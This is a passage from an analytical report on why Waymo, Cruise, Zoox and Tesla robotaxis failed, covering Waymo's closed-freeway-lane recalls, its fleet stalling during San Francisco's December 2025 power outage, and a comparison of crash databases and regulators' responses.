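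One sensible change in the repair requires a car to slow down when it "may be" in a construction zone, even if the software has not confirmed this. The car that was flooded in April also had a warning of possible danger, and an equivalent rule would have required it to stop.

### Closed lanes again in October and November

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and in three more on November 9, according to Waymo's new recall filing, 26E086 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing quoted by Wilkins), but three cars entered a construction zone three days later.

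California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson said in a statement published in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. He mentioned three cars on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, almost certainly the three in Waymo's filing. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that event to November 5, but KQED's account fits November 9.

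Waymo then paused freeway service everywhere, although the DMV's order applies only in California. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) lists the five areas that had freeway service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo filed the new recall on November 19. It had no final remedy yet and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed a companion recall the same day over cars that responded wrongly to manual traffic control at intersections.

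This was at least the third time in 2026 that Waymo had restricted freeway driving after such events. The restriction is much less targeted than the one for floods, which makes it more dependable. Waymo needs a correct forecast to keep cars away from flooded roads, but a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. The restriction also prevents all the freeway trips that the cars would have driven safely.

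### Whether the old fault returned

Waymo told reporters that the new recall stemmed from "unusual circumstances", and Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But a DMV spokesperson said that the November events came after corrective actions for "similar incidents" on May 18.

Much of the public information supports the DMV. The November 9 cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, as the May cars had. The new filing, as Wilkins quotes it, refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and a recognition failure was also one of the two causes in June. Freeway construction is routine, and although any single arrangement of cones may be unusual, a car that drives on freeways every day will keep encountering unusual ones.

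There is also some evidence for new variants. The first event in the new filing happened 14 weeks after freeway service resumed, so the June repair may have worked for the closures the cars encountered during the summer. Waymo may also have released software in the autumn that undid part of the repair. Different hardware is another possible explanation. In June, Waymo recalled only its fifth-generation system and wrote that products outside the recall could not drive on freeways without a human driver. The November recall also covers the sixth generation. If Waymo had extended driverless freeway driving to sixth-generation cars between the two recalls, tests of the June repair on the older system would have been weaker evidence that it worked on the newer one.

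The recognition fault probably remained in arrangements that the repair did not cover. Outsiders can't tell whether the priority fault remained too, because the published accounts of the November filing do not mention one. The spring and autumn events belong together if they are grouped by the response they require. In all of them the car should have stayed out of a closed lane, so the new details do not make this an unmodeled scenario.

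According to Rivers, the day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car came up behind a traffic break, in which police officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. The DMV cited this as one of its reasons for the order. A traffic break belongs in its own category because the car has to stay behind a moving police vehicle, possibly with no cones or signs. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break on an open freeway would not meet that condition. Waymo has not published a cause for this event, but it may have fixed the behavior only in the setting where it had already caused trouble.

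### The five questions

| | Flooded road, April 2026 | Closed freeway lanes, April and May 2026 | Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did documents name it beforehand? | Yes: driver's handbooks and, apparently, Waymo's own weather limits | Yes: driver's handbooks | Yes: Waymo's June recall filing |
| Had the fleet met it before? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed before April 11; yes by May | Yes: at least 13 entries |
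| Did the car detect the decisive feature? | Yes | No in Phoenix; unclear in the Bay Area | Not reliably |
| Which step erred? | The response to a correct detection | Recognition in Phoenix; recognition, priority or both in the Bay Area | Recognition and avoidance |
| What did the remedy change? | Operating limits, with a final remedy still to come in May | Software, data on planned closures and remote assistance | Operating limits, with a final remedy still to come |

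Both hazards were known scenarios handled badly. The ADS could detect impassable water, and Waymo had approved its cars for freeways. Waymo used the operating limits in the last row to gain time for a repair, not because floods and freeways were beyond what it had designed the system to do.

### What the recurrence implies about Waymo's tests

Waymo would not have returned to freeways in June without some evidence that the repair worked, but it has not published that evidence. Either Waymo expected its cars to enter closed lanes a few more times and accepted this, or its tests led it to expect fewer entries than occurred. The second explanation is more likely because Waymo filed another recall.

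A repair can pass a reasonable set of tests and still fail in service. Suppose Waymo's cars drive past 10,000 closed freeway lanes a week, an invented figure. Eleven entries into closed lanes in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9 would then be one failure in about 5,200 closures. A test set of 1,000 varied closures would have had about an 82% chance of producing no failures. Engineers would need to test about 130,000 varied closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that cars would enter closed lanes no more than once a month. These calculations treat each closure as independent, which is optimistic because three of the eleven entries happened together.

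The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. After a failure, engineers need to replay it and test variations on it, but these tests rest on the same assumptions as the repair. If the engineers blamed the trouble in May on certain gaps between cones, they would have changed the software to handle such gaps and then tested it on more of them. A high pass rate would be weak evidence that the software could handle a closure with a different layout. The repair may make the tested cases safe but leave other arrangements of the same hazard as dangerous as before.

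The standard for passing a test may also be a weakness. As with the school buses, all eleven autumn events would have passed a test that counted only collisions. Waymo also evaluates related scenarios as a group in its collision avoidance program, which is defensible when the bad results are scattered and mild, but much less so if they all come from one layout that every car in the fleet will handle the same way.

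Three of Waymo's repairs did not stop the behavior they were meant to fix, which gives more reason to doubt how Waymo approves its fixes than a single failure would. The April measures in Phoenix did not prevent the May entries, and the November 6 update did not prevent those of November 9. According to NHTSA, Waymo had also reported successful validation of its school bus hotfix, but its cars continued to pass buses illegally. Each repair may have reduced the risk, but nobody outside Waymo can calculate by how much without knowing how many closures and buses the cars met. In each case, Waymo put its cars back into the situation, or left them in it, before it had a repair that reliably worked.

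The DMV will keep the freeway restriction in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter adds that Waymo must prove its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. He says the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Those drives could provide better evidence than replays of the November events, because nobody will have chosen the closures for their similarity to an earlier failure. For the results to be reliable, Waymo would have to record every closure its cars pass, including the ones they handle correctly, and set the passing standard before it sees the results.

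## Waymo's stalled fleet in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco, largely because too many of them needed human help at once. The number of cars mattered here in a way it doesn't when a Waymo car drives into a closed freeway lane. A substation fire had cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on. Others stopped partway across, and drivers had to swerve around them.

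### How the cars handled dark signals

California law requires drivers to stop at a dark signal, then cross when it is safe. Waymo designed its ADS to treat such a signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the power cut, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

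Sometimes, however, the ADS asks remote assistance to confirm that it may cross. This check makes sense because a signal that looks dark may be a working one that the car has failed to read, and a car that treats a red light as a stop sign could pull out into cross traffic. Waymo introduced the checks early in its driverless service as a precaution. Its lawyer said at a January hearing, transcribed in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), that the company had designed them to favor asking.

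The fullest account is a filing that Waymo (2026) made on January 30 to the same commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger service in California. According to the filing, a car that asks an agent about a dark signal waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly. The cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or call them back to depots.

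Waymo has not fully explained why the surge in requests came two hours after the outage peaked, which was at around 3 p.m. according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, blamed the scale of the blackout as it lasted into the evening and the system's caution at fully dark signals. Unlit signals may also have been harder for the cars to recognize after sunset, shortly before 5 p.m., but Waymo has not given this as a cause.

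Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, nearly two per car on average.

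The 7,000 crossings and 1,593 stops are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Waymo wrote that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. Waymo has not reported how many crossings followed a long wait.

### A queue for human help

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that each of its remote agents answers one car's request and then returns to a general pool to wait for a request from another car. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Agents are allowed to answer only the types of request they are certified for, so fewer may be available for questions about dark traffic signals. Waymo has not disclosed how many agents were working on December 20.

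A shared pool of remote staff is efficient as long as cars need help at different times, but a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help with the same problem at once.

In an example with invented numbers, 20 agents each clear two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If cars send 100 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. Delays can build up quickly because each new request must wait for the agents to clear the backlog ahead of it at 40 a minute.

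| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 15 minutes |

The wait reaches two minutes, the CPUC's threshold, after 80 seconds. Doubling the number of agents would slow the backlog's growth to 20 requests a minute. Waymo would need 50 agents or 60% fewer requests to keep up.

The backlog would also clear slowly. If requests fell to 20 a minute after ten minutes, the agents could work through only 20 waiting requests a minute and would need another half hour to clear them all. This helps explain why suspending the ride service did not clear the streets at once. Cars without passengers still had to cross dark intersections to reach a depot.

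A real backlog would not grow this steadily. A waiting car does not send a request about the next intersection, which reduces new requests, and a car may resolve its situation before an agent answers. But stopped cars can also create more problems. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a company may struggle to untangle them if its remote assistance treats each car separately.

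### Why tests of one car would miss this

A car at a dark traffic signal is a familiar scenario, and a developer can test it by simulating one car at one intersection. If the simulated remote agent responds to the car's request for help within seconds, the car crosses and passes the test. Repeating that test would not show engineers what happens when hundreds of cars request help at the same time.

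The formula for overall risk gives each type of encounter a fixed chance of failure, r_i, but here r_i depends on how many other cars are requesting help. In the invented example, r_i stays low while requests are well under 40 a minute and rises sharply once they exceed 40. Adding up the results of single-car tests therefore underestimates the risk, even if every test is accurate.

The same threshold weakens the evidence from earlier outages. Waymo wrote that its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages. In the example, an outage that produced 30 requests a minute would cause no lasting backlog, but one about three times as large would stall much of the fleet.

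Koopman made a similar distinction when Yoshida interviewed him for *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* He called stopping correctly at one dead signal "table stakes" and said the next question was what happens when all the signals go out. Even if 98% of 1,000 cars handle that, 20 are still in trouble. He also warned of "common cause failure", in which the whole fleet makes the same mistake, as two Waymo cars did with the towed pickup in Phoenix.

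Common cause failure only partly explains the stalled fleet, because the cars in San Francisco also delayed one another. Each car was following a reasonable rule, but its request could wait for many minutes behind other cars' requests. In Phoenix, by contrast, the second car would have hit the pickup even if the first car had never encountered it.

A test of one car could still have revealed part of the problem. Engineers could have delayed the agent's answer by 15 minutes and checked whether the car waited in a traffic lane or pulled over. Waymo told Markey that its cars can pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance, but it has not said whether a very late answer triggers the same response. Aurora, the self-driving truck company, told him that its trucks must remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway, if an agent fails to respond for any reason.

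To estimate how likely such a delay is, a developer has to test the fleet and its staff together. Waymo could simulate several hundred cars in a blackout and send their requests to a model of its agent pool. Waymo already forecasts requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to decide how many agents it needs, but a forecast based on ordinary days would not account for a blackout unless someone added one.

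### Blocked ambulances and busy phone lines

City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one for 41 minutes. A stalled Waymo car also held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The agency cautions that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

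The backlog cannot explain every incident. A Waymo car was in firefighters' way when they reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that cell service also failed in places. Extra agents would not help a car that has lost its connection, though Waymo has not named lost connections as a cause.

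During the blackout, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to get cars moved. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told city supervisors in March that the surge in the cars' requests for remote assistance, which delayed help to the cars, had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

### Whether Waymo should have expected it

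Waymo called the power cut a "novel challenge" for its fleet. Its best argument is that its cars crossed thousands of dark signals, and that the stalls happened because the outage was unusually large and long. The power cut was severe enough for the city to advise residents to stay home.

San Francisco's agencies replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen, however a company describes them, and that emergency plans should expand as the fleet grows. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. He has also proposed a full-scale drill in the city, like the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years.

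The critics are right that the event was foreseeable. Large power cuts are a well-known hazard, and Waymo knew that its cars sometimes asked for help at dark signals and how many agents it had. It could have combined these facts in a rough calculation before December. It also had a warning on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to its hotline during another city emergency without getting an effective response.

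Regulators had also recognized stalled robotaxis as a problem. In November 2024, the CPUC adopted new reporting rules that defined a stoppage event. In January 2026, Waymo's lawyer claimed that even the total number of stops on December 20 was a trade secret, but the company released it three weeks later. Waymo still has not published how long the stops lasted or where they happened, which the city wants to know for its emergency planning.

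Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. Commissioner Baker's proposed decision, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers permits, airports and several other matters but has no section on power cuts or fleet emergencies. The rulemaking remains open.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for spikes in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out and notify the cars there. Jain said in March that a car in such a region does not need to contact remote assistance at a dark signal, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

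Marking a region as blacked out is a sensible remedy because a signal that looks dark there is much more likely to be out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one signal in 10,000 is out and that a car mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. About half the signals that look dark to the car are then working, so it should ask for confirmation. In a blackout that has put out 90% of signals, only about one dark-looking signal in 90,000 is working, and asking adds little. The risk of mistaking a working signal for a dark one is greater near the edge of the region and after power returns, so Waymo has to keep its map of the outage current.

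The remedy also avoids depending on a correct human answer, which Waymo did not get about the school bus in Austin three weeks later. But it addresses only one question, and after an earthquake cars might need answers about rubble, crowds and broken pipes, which no single message to the fleet could provide.

Waymo told the supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents and trained its hotline staff further, but would not say how many people it had added. Since July 2026, state law has required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary, which limits demand for remote help.

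No public evidence yet shows how Waymo's changes would work in another blackout of this size. Its cars have since stalled in groups for other reasons. On July 4, 2026, dozens got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo paused all service in San Francisco in November ahead of storms, after its cars had caused backups during flooding the week before. Pausing service in advance works for forecast storms but not for a substation fire, which comes without warning.

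### The five questions

| | One car at a dark signal | Many cars sharing one pool of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did documents name it beforehand? | Yes: state law and Waymo's own design | Only in part: regulators had defined stoppage events, but no public document described this overload |
| Had the fleet met it before? | Yes, in smaller outages | Not on this scale, by Waymo's account |
| Did the car detect the decisive feature? | Usually, though it sometimes asked for confirmation | No: the decisive feature was the backlog, which the car's sensors could not detect |
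| Which step erred? | None in most crossings | Remote advice, which came too late, and the rule that made cars wait for it |
| What did the remedy change? | Cars in a marked blackout no longer need to ask | Surge alerts, outage information and staffing |

The power cut created two scenarios that required different responses. A car at a dark signal has to stop and take its turn, which Waymo's cars mostly did correctly. A company whose fleet is overloading its agents with requests has to reduce the number of requests and get waiting cars out of the way. The overload was probably an unmodeled scenario, since Waymo called the event novel and added an alert for such surges only afterwards, though it has not disclosed whether it had ever tested for one. Waymo could still have identified this scenario before the blackout.

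## What the cases show when sorted by the same questions

Eight of the thirteen robotaxi failures in the table below came from known scenarios that the system handled badly, and only one probably came from an unmodeled scenario. An event has more than one row if different parts of it required different responses, so the Cruise dragging has three. The table leaves out cases of single Waymo cars at dark traffic signals because those cars mostly crossed correctly.

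The last column also rates the evidence. "Firm" means a document, an earlier incident or the software's own design shows that people knew of the situation. "Fair" means the company's account supports the verdict but leaves a gap. "Weak" means the verdict rests mainly on a lack of public evidence to the contrary.

| Failure | Named beforehand? | Met before? | Decisive feature detected? | Step that erred | What the remedy changed | Verdict (evidence) |
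|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023: pedestrian thrown into lane | No known document | No known case | Late | Tracking | Nothing reported | Untested combination (weak) |
| Cruise, 2023: collision in the next lane | In general terms | Not disclosed | Yes | Prediction and planning | Nothing reported | Undetermined |
| Cruise, 2023: moving off after the impact | Yes: company protocol | No known case | In part | Locating the impact, map, rule on moving | Software | Known, handled badly (firm) |
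| Cruise, 2023: articulated bus | Only as ordinary bus traffic | Yes, with earlier software | Yes | Prediction | Software | Untested combination (fair) |
| Waymo, 2023: towed pickup | Only broadly | Not disclosed | Yes | Prediction | Software | Untested combination (fair) |
| Waymo, 2024: utility pole | Apparently: map specifications | Not disclosed | The pole, but not the danger | Scoring and map | Software and map | Known, handled badly (fair) |
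| Waymo, 2022–25: gates and chains | Yes: internal safety processes | Yes | Sometimes | Detection or response | Software | Known, handled badly (firm) |
| Waymo, 2025: school buses, recalled events | Yes: state law | Yes | Yes, by Waymo's account | Priority between rules | Software | Known, handled badly (firm) |
| Waymo, January 2026: school bus | Yes: state law, recall filing | Yes | In part | Remote advice | Not disclosed | Known, handled badly (firm) |
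| Waymo, 2026: flooded road | Yes: driver's handbooks | Not disclosed | Yes | Response to detection | Operating limits | Known, handled badly (firm) |
| Waymo, spring 2026: closed freeway lanes | Yes: driver's handbooks | Yes, by May | Not in Phoenix | Recognition, priority or both | Software, closure data, remote assistance | Known, handled badly (firm) |
| Waymo, autumn 2026: closed freeway lanes | Yes: recall filing | Yes | Not reliably | Recognition and avoidance | Operating limits | Known, handled badly (firm) |
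| Waymo, 2025: overload of remote staff in power cut | Only in part | Not on this scale | No | Late remote advice, rule on waiting | Alerts, outage data, staffing | Unmodeled (weak) |

All seven firm verdicts are for known scenarios, partly because these are easier to prove. One dated document can prove that a company knew of a situation, but proving that its scenario catalogue lacked the situation requires the catalogue itself, which is unpublished. The evidence for an unmodeled scenario will therefore usually look weaker, even when that verdict is right.

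The detection column also shows that in six rows, the car had detected the object or event that should have changed its behavior, and the error came later, in prediction, scoring, priorities or the choice of response. Perception was clearly at fault in fewer rows, most obviously in the case of the closed freeway lanes.

The totals depend on how the rows are divided. Counting the school buses once and the closed lanes once would leave six known scenarios out of eleven. The totals also don't measure how dangerous each kind of situation is per encounter. Even if the count of eight known failures to one unmodeled failure is right, unmodeled situations are more dangerous per encounter if they make up less than a ninth of all encounters, and they almost certainly make up far less.

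### How much of the pattern could be bias

Nine of the thirteen cases come from recalls, which tend to involve defects that a company can identify and fix. A rule with the wrong priority fits that description better than a chain of events that nobody expected. Seven of the nine recall cases were known scenarios handled badly, but among the other four, only the January school bus pass was. Those four cases do not support the pattern seen in the recalls, but they are too few to rule it out.

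Those four are skewed as well. The Cruise crash and the San Francisco power cut became famous because they were dramatic, and dramatic events tend to be unusual. If recalls overrepresent known scenarios and news coverage overrepresents unusual ones, the true share of known scenarios lies between the shares in the two groups.

Hindsight can also make a situation look better known than it was. Counting only documents and practices that predate the failure helps less than it seems to, because traffic law and driver's handbooks mention most road hazards, which makes a "yes" in the second column easy to get. Recurrence is much better evidence that a situation was known. Waymo's cars hit gates and chains, passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes after the company had learned of earlier failures of the same kind. The utility pole case is the most exposed to hindsight bias, because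 the evidence that Waymo already had a map specification for such poles comes from the wording of a filing it wrote after the crash.

Companies also write most of the record, and their wording affects how other people classify a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect by having a language model sort the crash narratives companies send to NHTSA. In 26 crashes, the form's fields for damaged areas showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The model classified only seven of them that way from the narratives, although its instructions were to use the geometry of the contact and ignore fault. Narratives also leave things out. In about 46% of the crashes where the form named a police agency elsewhere, the narrative mentioned neither the police nor anything else serious, so the crash looked too minor to report to police.

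However, a company's incentives can favor either verdict. Describing a defect narrowly, as Waymo did with the towed pickup, makes it look rare. But describing it as a specific, corrected error can reassure a regulator more than admitting that the company had not imagined the situation.

How broadly each failure is described has the largest effect on the totals. NHTSA's standard typology of pre-crash situations has only 37 types. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts 23 that involve another road user and 14 that involve a single vehicle, an object, an animal or an evasive maneuver. In categories that broad, a pedestrian thrown from a car's roof counts as a pedestrian in the road. If every row were described that broadly, twelve of the thirteen failures would count as known, all except the overload of Waymo's remote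 staff.

If every row were described as narrowly as the companies' accounts allow, only three would still count as known scenarios: gates and chains, the January school bus and the flooded road. Waymo's cars had hit gates and chains repeatedly, and in the other two cases the software had already identified the exact danger or asked the relevant question. The remaining five would become untested combinations, such as a school bus combined with an ADS assessment that the car is blocking it.

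The number of known scenarios can thus be anything from three to twelve, depending partly on how situations are grouped. Grouping them by the response they require gives eight. This rule is the most useful for an engineer, who has to make the car respond correctly, but a count of known scenarios still means little unless its author states the rule used.

Waymo accounts for nine rows and Cruise for the other four, so the pattern may reflect how these two companies built their systems. Waymo drives far more than its competitors and files more reports. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In Jang's data for 2021 to 2024, companies listed 456 crashes as having no driver or operator of any kind, and 455 were Waymo's. Cruise's driverless crashes are missing from that group because Cruise recorded a remote operator instead.

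### Zoox, Tesla and Apollo Go

Zoox is the best check on this because its recall reports describe causes in about as much detail as Waymo's. Four of the five Zoox recalls examined here look like known scenarios handled badly, and one looks like an untested combination.

The plainest example involves staying in lane at intersections, a routine part of driving. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes 62 occasions between August and December 2025 on which its vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. Zoox found several causes, including mislabeled double-parked vehicles and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. A software update in November fixed only some of them. Another Zoox recall followed crashes in April 2024. In one, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a bicyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind.

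Another case resembles the Cruise dragging. On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes this to software that could, in "certain rare scenarios", stop detecting a person lying right beside a stationary or very slow vehicle. Eighteen months earlier, Cruise had published a recall over a car that started moving while a person was on the ground. Zoox also had a separate system to detect impacts and alert remote staff, so it had considered what should happen after a collision. Either that system missed the impact or its alert did not keep the robotaxi still.

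The fourth known scenario is a fire. On June 20, 2026, heavy smoke hid a fire scene that had no cones around it, and an empty Zoox robotaxi drove in, then braked hard. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) calls this "the only event of this kind" the company has experienced. But Zoox also wrote that the new software "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so its engineers had evidently foreseen smoke.

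One case, a Zoox robotaxi's collision in Las Vegas in April 2025, likely involved an untested combination of a familiar scenario and a higher speed. A car pulled slowly out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane and stopped, but the robotaxi had predicted with high confidence that the car would keep moving and planned its own path accordingly. Cars pulling out of driveways are a standard test, but Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) explains that the fault appeared only above 40 mph. Zoox confirmed this by simulation and analysis within two days of the crash. It could probably have found the fault beforehand by running the same scenario at higher speeds, though it has not said which speeds it had tested.

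These five cases weaken the objection that the pattern is limited to Waymo and Cruise, but all five are recalls, so they don't reduce the bias from relying on recalls.

Tesla's record is thinner. Until 2026 the company redacted the whole narrative in every crash report on its Austin robotaxis, so outsiders could not sort any of the crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes the narratives Tesla later released, for crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. A safety monitor was in the car during every crash.

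In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, usually while it was stopped. In one crash, a dog ran into the car, and in another, the car touched a curb after a puncture. In five crashes, the ADS hit something stationary: a chain at a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch, a wooden electrical pole, a curb, and a parked tow truck. In the other two, a remote operator had taken over and steered the car into a fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other.

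All seven objects are ordinary, and Waymo had filed recalls over a utility pole and over chains before Tesla's cars hit the same kinds of things. Such hazards were therefore already documented, which suggests that Tesla's cars handled known scenarios badly. The summaries do not establish whether Tesla's cars had met such objects before, whether the ADS detected them, which step failed or what Tesla changed. The causes are thus undetermined, and the case for known scenarios handled badly is weaker than for any of the Zoox recalls.

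Tesla's reporting has had other gaps. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) says the company filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla still redacts nearly everything in its reports on driver-assistance systems. The redactions prevent anyone from checking whether these systems, which need a human driver, fail in the same situations as robotaxis.

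Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, operates mainly outside the United States, so NHTSA's recall and crash reporting rules mostly don't cover it. News coverage can show that one of its cars failed, but rarely which part of the software was at fault or whether Baidu had tested for the situation. Sorting its failures by the same five questions would require disclosures from Baidu or a Chinese regulator.

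### What the crash databases add

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Several researchers have sorted these reports by crash type, which avoids the bias toward recalls. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Analysts read the reports and classified each crash by type, location and the vehicle's movement beforehand.

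Of the 1,437 crashes that involved light vehicles, 31% were rear-end crashes and 21% were angle crashes or sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. Another 20% fell into a mixed group, mostly other vehicles backing into the automated one. Only 10% were forward impacts with an object, a pedestrian, an animal or a parked vehicle. The other vehicle struck the automated one in 97% of the rear-end crashes, and the automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of crashes with the ADS engaged.

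Other studies found much the same. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 970 California reports. The largest class, at 27%, was rear-end crashes in which the automated vehicle was stopped. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) describes 1,477 crashes that happened mainly on city streets and at intersections, in clear weather and on dry roads. These studies draw on overlapping sets of crashes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

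Few of these crashes count as failures of the automated system. Teoh and colleagues coded 736 crashes by hand. They settled a case when two of the three authors agreed and discussed the rest. They judged the automated vehicle to be the main contributor in 52 crashes and possibly in another 25, about one in ten altogether.

Jang compared the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. Left turns and similar turns across another vehicle's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between about a fifth and just over half of the human share. These figures are shares of crashes, not crashes per mile. They also depend on crash types assigned by a language model, which matched the official type about 74% of the time where it could be checked, though Jang found that such errors probably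 made the difference in single-vehicle crashes look too small.

Crash databases show that robotaxis mostly crash in ordinary places and ways, but they don't show whether the scenarios were known. They assign every crash a familiar type because the types are based on crashes between human drivers. The Cruise dragging counts as a pedestrian crash, and a collision with a badly aligned towed vehicle counts as an angle crash or a sideswipe. The coding doesn't record whether a crash involved an untested combination of familiar elements, which is the category that matters most for separating the two explanations.

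The databases also leave out failures without a crash, including most of those involving school buses, freeway closures and the power cut. In a June 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require reports on traffic violations, sudden stoppages and interference with emergency vehicles, and to collect each company's mileage. Those changes would provide a much less selective set of failures to sort.

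### The dispute over "edge cases"

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA sent developers of driverless systems a letter describing "a clear pattern" of automated vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones (NHTSA, 2026). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and that the inability to handle them "represents a functional insufficiency". He gave the companies until the end of the month to meet with the agency and present solutions.

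The letter doesn't name a company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported that Waymo was clearly its target. Waymo declined to comment, and NHTSA had not yet opened a formal investigation into the issue. Zoox submitted the first version of its smoke recall the same day.

Morrison's two statements are separate claims. Calling the problem a functional insufficiency places the fault in the design, but it does not establish how often emergency scenes occur, because a rare condition can trigger a functional insufficiency as easily as a common one. The letter gives no figures on how common such scenes are, although fires, crashes and police stops happen daily in any large city.

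Developers often stress that failures are rare and that their overall crash rates are low. Waymo called the towed pickup "exceptionally rare" and attributed its latest closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances". It responded to complaints about school buses by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries. Such claims can be true and still mislead, because an event that is rare for each car can happen often across a fleet as large as Waymo's.

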